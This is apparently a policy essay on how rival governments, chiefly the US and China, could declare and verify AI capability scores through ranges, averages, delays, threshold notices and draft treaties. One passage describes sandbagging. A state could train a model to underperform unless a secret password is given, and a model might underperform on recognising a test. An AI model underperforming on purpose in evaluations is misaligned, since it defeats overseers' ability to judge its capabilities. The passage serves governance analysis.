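This gap matters more for AI than it did for plutonium. Shea recalls that the Trilateral Initiative's working group thought cheating might become strategically important at a loss of about 1% of the monitored stock, and chose its sample sizes with that in mind. Inspectors could accept some uncertainty about the rest. A state with 100 AI models could submit 99 honestly and withhold the only strategically important one.

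To rule out a secret training run, a rival would have to look beyond the test. Scher and Thiergart describe how governments could count a country's AI chips and check records of how they were used, to show that too little computing time was left for such a run. Even if the country reported its score only as a range, combining that range with the chip figures would hint at how good its methods are. Checking the declaration would therefore give up some of the secrecy that the range was meant to preserve.

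Interviews and whistleblower protection require less technology, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up both within a year or so. Spies may also notice a powerful system from its effects on the economy or the armed forces. But Scher and Thiergart warn that its use in cyber operations or in developing further AI may be hard to detect, and those are among the uses a rival would most want to know about.

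A chip or a proof also would not show that the state tested the model with full effort. Even honest testers often miss what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test of finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw, on which GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded 5% of the time. When another team gave it better tools and instructions, it succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt, and every time when it could try repeatedly.

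A state that wanted to look weak could produce the first kind of result on purpose. Agreeing on the tools and instructions would rule out the crudest methods, but the state could still train the model to do badly unless its instructions contained a secret password. The weights would be identical in the test and in use, so the fingerprints would match. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might underperform without being trained to if it recognised that it was being tested.

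A checked declaration of "160 to 170" gives the rival good evidence that the model can score at least 160. Whether 170 is the maximum still depends on the declaring state's honesty and skill. A planner who already assumes the model scores 170 therefore has no firm reason to rule out a higher score.

The rival's own testers could train the model further on examples of a task, as evaluators sometimes do, to see whether it can perform better than it has shown. This may expose deliberate failure at tasks that people can demonstrate, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of abilities that no human has. Further training would also require much closer access to the model than a fixed list of questions does. Scher and Thiergart think such work might fit better in a mutually trusted data centre than in a sealed chip, because the two sides would have to approve every new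 experiment before it ran on the chip. They suspect it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced AI.

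## How much reassurance does each method leave?

A government worried about another state's AI wants to know whether that state is far ahead, whether it has passed a dangerous threshold, and whether its progress has jumped. An exact, current score helps answer all three questions. A range, an average or a delayed score helps with only some of them, so the government may not learn what it most wants to know even if it believes every declaration.

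A range gives a rough idea of the gap. If a government's own best model scores 155 and its rival declares "160 to 170", the government is 5 to 15 points behind, or four months to a year. A year-old exact score gives a better estimate while the trend holds, because the government can project it forwards to within about three points. An average reveals little about the gap unless the government can work out the best model's score by subtraction. However, the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues shows that knowing the gap won't necessarily calm a close rival.

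To answer the second question, the government needs only a boundary between bands at the threshold, like the 200-tonne line that makes a chemical site eligible for inspection. A late report is much less useful, because a state that scored 156 a year ago has probably passed 170 by now.

Deciding where to put the threshold is harder. In *The Closing Window*, which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that benchmarks often miss important abilities. This makes it hard to infer from a result how dangerous a model is, and harder still to set clear red lines. A government that hears "below 170" therefore has definite information about the ECI score but knows much less about the danger.

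The third question is the most demanding, because a report has to be both prompt and detailed to reveal a jump.

### One jump, five ways of reporting it

Suppose state B's best model scores 155 at the start and improves by 15 points a year, or 3.75 points a quarter. Just before the report at month 6, its score jumps by another 10 points, reaching 172.5 instead of the 162.5 expected from the trend. The table shows what B would report under each method, and what would happen if the score instead rose from 160.5 to 169.5 in one quarter. The last row shows the early-release rule, under which B must say so within a month if its score is more than five points above the projection.

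| Method | Report at month 3 | Report at month 6 | When a rival can see the jump | If the score goes from 160.5 to 169.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact score every quarter | 158.75 | 172.5 | Month 6 | Visible at once |
| Ten-point bands with edges at 150, 160 and 170 | 150 to 160 | 170 to 180 | Month 6, because B skips a band | Invisible, because B stays in the same band |
| Average of five models | Up 3.75 points | Up 5.75 points | Perhaps never | About one extra point |
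| Exact score after 12 months | 143.75 | 147.5 | Month 18 | Visible a year later |
| Early release above the projection | Nothing | A notice within a month | Month 7 at the latest | A notice, but only just |

These illustrative figures use invented scores and assume honest reports, no measurement error and the same steady growth before and after the jump.

The bands do well here partly by luck. B was only 1.25 points below an edge before the jump, so it crossed two edges at once. With edges at 155, 165 and 175, it would have moved up only one band. If ten-point bands are positioned at random, a rise of 13.75 points crosses two edges only 37.5% of the time. Otherwise B moves up one band, as it would through ordinary growth in more than a third of quarters. A rival could tell the jump from ordinary growth only if B's earlier moves had already revealed roughly where B was in its band.

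In the counter-case, the bands hide the jump for much longer than one report. A quarter later, B scores 173.25 and declares "170 to 180", about when a rival that had followed its steady growth would expect it to, so the rival concludes that B has only just passed 170. Nine months after the jump, B passes 180 a quarter earlier than expected, but by then a slightly better year could also explain the difference.

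If the other four models improve at the usual rate, the average rises by 5.75 points at month 6, with 3.75 points coming from ordinary growth and only 2 from the jump. B could get the same 2 points by replacing its weakest model with one that scores 10 points higher. The average hides the jump well unless a rival knows the other four scores, in which case the rival can find it by subtraction.

With the 12-month lag, a rival that projects B's old scores forwards underestimates B by 10 points for a year. At month 18 it receives B's score of 172.5, adds 15 and correctly puts B at 187.5. Only then does it discover its error, too late to do anything about the jump itself.

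Both jumps trigger the early-release rule, but the smaller one is only 5.25 points above the projection. The standard error of a recent ECI score is about 2 points, so in practice the chance that the smaller jump would require B to give notice is close to even.

In most quarters there is no jump, and reassurance depends on what a rival can rule out. An exact score that matches the trend rules out any jump larger than the measurement error. If B declares the same ten-point band twice, its score can't have risen by more than ten points in between. An average that matches the trend is weaker evidence, because a ten-point jump in one model could be offset by four others that each scored 2.5 points below trend. Delayed results alone can't rule out a jump in the past year.

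### Exact for some, vague for others

Two governments could combine the methods. Each might give exact scores in confidence to a few of the other's officials, score ranges to all members of a treaty, and full results to the public a year later. Each would also give immediate notice if a model passed an agreed threshold.

Specialists in AI risk already favour limiting detail when sharing other information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants wanted to share general findings widely but keep detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some suggested giving each audience a different level of detail, according to its security clearance or legal mandate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels at which companies could share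 internal test results with outside evaluators. More detail helps the evaluators check a company's safety claims but increases the security risk and the company's workload.

In those schemes, the source gives the most detail to the people it trusts most. Between rival states, however, the exact score would go to officials who work for the adversary. Confidentiality would keep it from third countries, competing companies and the public, but not from the rival's military planners. The top tier therefore removes most of the protection that a band provides. It makes sense if a state mainly fears how third parties would use the score, for example a country that might attack if it saw weakness. If the state fears the rival itself, it has to give the exact scores to a neutral body or keep them to itself.

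Leaks are the most obvious drawback. If each official who knows a score has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10% with ten officials and 63% with a hundred. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why the number of officials has to stay small. Hackers could also steal the scores. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends treating any system for sharing AI security information as a high-value asset, because a breach could leave everyone less safe than before.

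If a state uses more than one method, a rival can also combine the reports to estimate its score more precisely. Suppose B declares "170 to 180" today and publishes last year's exact score, 155. Projecting that score forwards gives 170, with an error of perhaps three points either way. Using both reports, the rival can place B between 170 and 173, instead of only within the declared ten-point range.

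An immediate notice has a different problem, since somebody has to decide that it is due. *AI Security Priorities* advises people who share security information to put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness. For a threshold notice, that could mean one sentence reporting that a model has passed 170, with the test results to follow. Governments would also need companies to tell them in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise for cases where a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with: "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The assessment criticises this wording as vague, and a rival government could hardly rely on a notice that depended on it.

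Companies may also withhold information if reporting it exposes them to lawsuits. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks early, who otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

### Sharing among partners

The most detailed advice on who should receive test results concerns friendly governments. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with the international network of such institutes. For each kind of information, she asks whether it includes companies' secrets and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked.

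Her answers put information into three groups. Evaluation standards and testing software are "no brainers", which the institutes should share by default. Results for a model already in use fall into a "gray area", and whether to share them depends on how detailed they are. Results for an unreleased model are "high trust" information, which the institutes shouldn't give to the network by default but might share with a particular ally.

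Thurnherr worries that leaked results could point competitors towards lines of research they wouldn't have thought promising. She also expects companies to stop cooperating with an institute that passes on too much, especially if no law compels them to share.

If unreleased models' results are too sensitive for a network of partners, they are presumably far too sensitive to give a rival by default. Yet the rival would learn the most from those results. Thurnherr's scheme makes sharing easier once a model is in use, so it works like a delay that ends with an event instead of on a set date. If B released its 172.5 model at month 9, a rival might learn the score three months after the jump. If B kept the model for its armed forces, the rival might never learn the score.

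### A draft agreement between the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the treaty text that comes closest to including capability declarations, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing.

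An appendix describes how the two countries might get there in stages. In the second stage, they would confidentially tell each other every year about the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their "high-consequence AI systems", and the location and capacity of data centres. Weights and algorithms would stay secret. Each country would also tell the other in advance about major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call this path a hypothetical scenario and don't recommend it as such.

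With yearly reports, a rival could learn of a jump in capability almost a year late if it came just after a report. In the illustration, B would disclose 155 at the start and 180 at month 12, when the trend would have given 170, and the rival would learn of the jump six months late. Advance notice of training runs might help, but only if the jump came from a large run. Barnett, who works at the same institute, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the upper end of that range, a state could make a big advance without reaching the threshold for notice.

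The disclosures would also cover both capabilities and computing, which together hint at how good a state's methods are.

Under the finished agreement, governments would get less detail about tests. An international technical body would run the tests and could give member governments a summary. Its director-general could release the details to governments or the public if that might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This arrangement avoids giving exact scores directly to a rival. But the United States and China would each have a veto over the body's decisions, so either could presumably try to block the release if it had something to hide.

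### Liu Chong's alternative to a red line

Liu Chong heads a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. At the end of September 2026, the South China Morning Post reported his proposals for the new dialogue with the United States. 최 summarises them for the South Korean news agency Newspim in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*.

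Liu argues that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He would have the two countries adjust their level of response as the risk changes, instead of agreeing on abstract red lines. That requires a common language for risk. They would have to agree on when a model's independent behaviour becomes dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should make developers slow or stop training. He doesn't think they need to share core technology or model parameters.

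The recent trend supports his objection to fixed lines. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, the frontier would pass a line at 170 in less than three months, and each new record model after that would trigger the same notice. A line that moved with the trend, like the five-point margin in the early-release rule, would stay informative for longer, but it would miss a danger that both countries approached at the normal speed.

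Liu's proposal doesn't include a way for either side to know that the other's risk had changed. For AI capability, they would need some kind of report. A shared vocabulary would make that report easier to understand but no more exact. His approach might work better for declaring a change in capability, such as "our best model has improved much faster than expected", than for declaring its level. In the illustration, that statement at month 6 would have warned the rival without revealing the 172.5.

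Unlike some others at CICIR, Li Yan, who directs its institute for technology and cybersecurity, has proposed red lines. Li's article after the September summit, *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, called for early warnings, a system for reporting security incidents and clear red lines for high-risk behaviour. These lines would apply to what an AI system does, which may be easier to agree on than a line for how capable it is.

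### Tell everything, or tell nothing?

Ranges, averages and delays are all compromises, and a government could reject them for revealing too much or too little. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) comes closest to making a full case for openness. It calls for early agreements against secrecy, arguing that without them countries may be unable to trust each other not to run secret, undetectable AI projects. Its suggestions include tracking all AI chips and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines. These measures concern where AI development happens and don't require governments to exchange every score, but the reasoning extends to scores, because a range or a delay can also hide a jump in capability.

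Barnett makes a narrower proposal, that the United States and China update each other on their internal AI capabilities. The updates would help each country judge whether the other was approaching a catastrophically dangerous system, and would build the minimum trust they need before they can agree on checks. He doesn't specify how exact the updates should be.

Full openness would probably hurt the United States more than China. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains, so American testers can already study those models as closely as they like. The leading American models are mostly closed, and Liu wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about risks. But openness about military models and Chinese models that are never released might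 hurt China just as much.

President Trump has made clear that he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China, VOA reported. This suggests he would oppose declaring capability scores, which would make him the most prominent opponent, though he hasn't publicly addressed them. The argument against declaring scores is that a leading state's scores could help a rival catch up. Former American officials have defended AI safety talks because the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Beijing would presumably want the same insight into the United States.

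Governments may also leave the systems that matter most out of any exchange of scores. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that states have strategic reasons to conceal the models they use in diplomacy, intelligence and security, and even the standards they use to test them. The paper favours more shared evaluation, but a sceptic could cite this secrecy to argue that declarations aren't worth the trouble.

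Silence is also risky for the state that keeps it. If a rival overestimates its AI capability, the state has no established way to correct the mistake, and an exact score first reported during a crisis might look like a bluff.

Trump's position leaves some room for limited reporting. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) records him saying on 20 November that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". A notice that a model had passed a threshold would probably fit his wish to protect the American lead better than regular scores would, because the two governments would exchange nothing until one of them passed it. But the leading country would normally pass it first and would have to tell the other.
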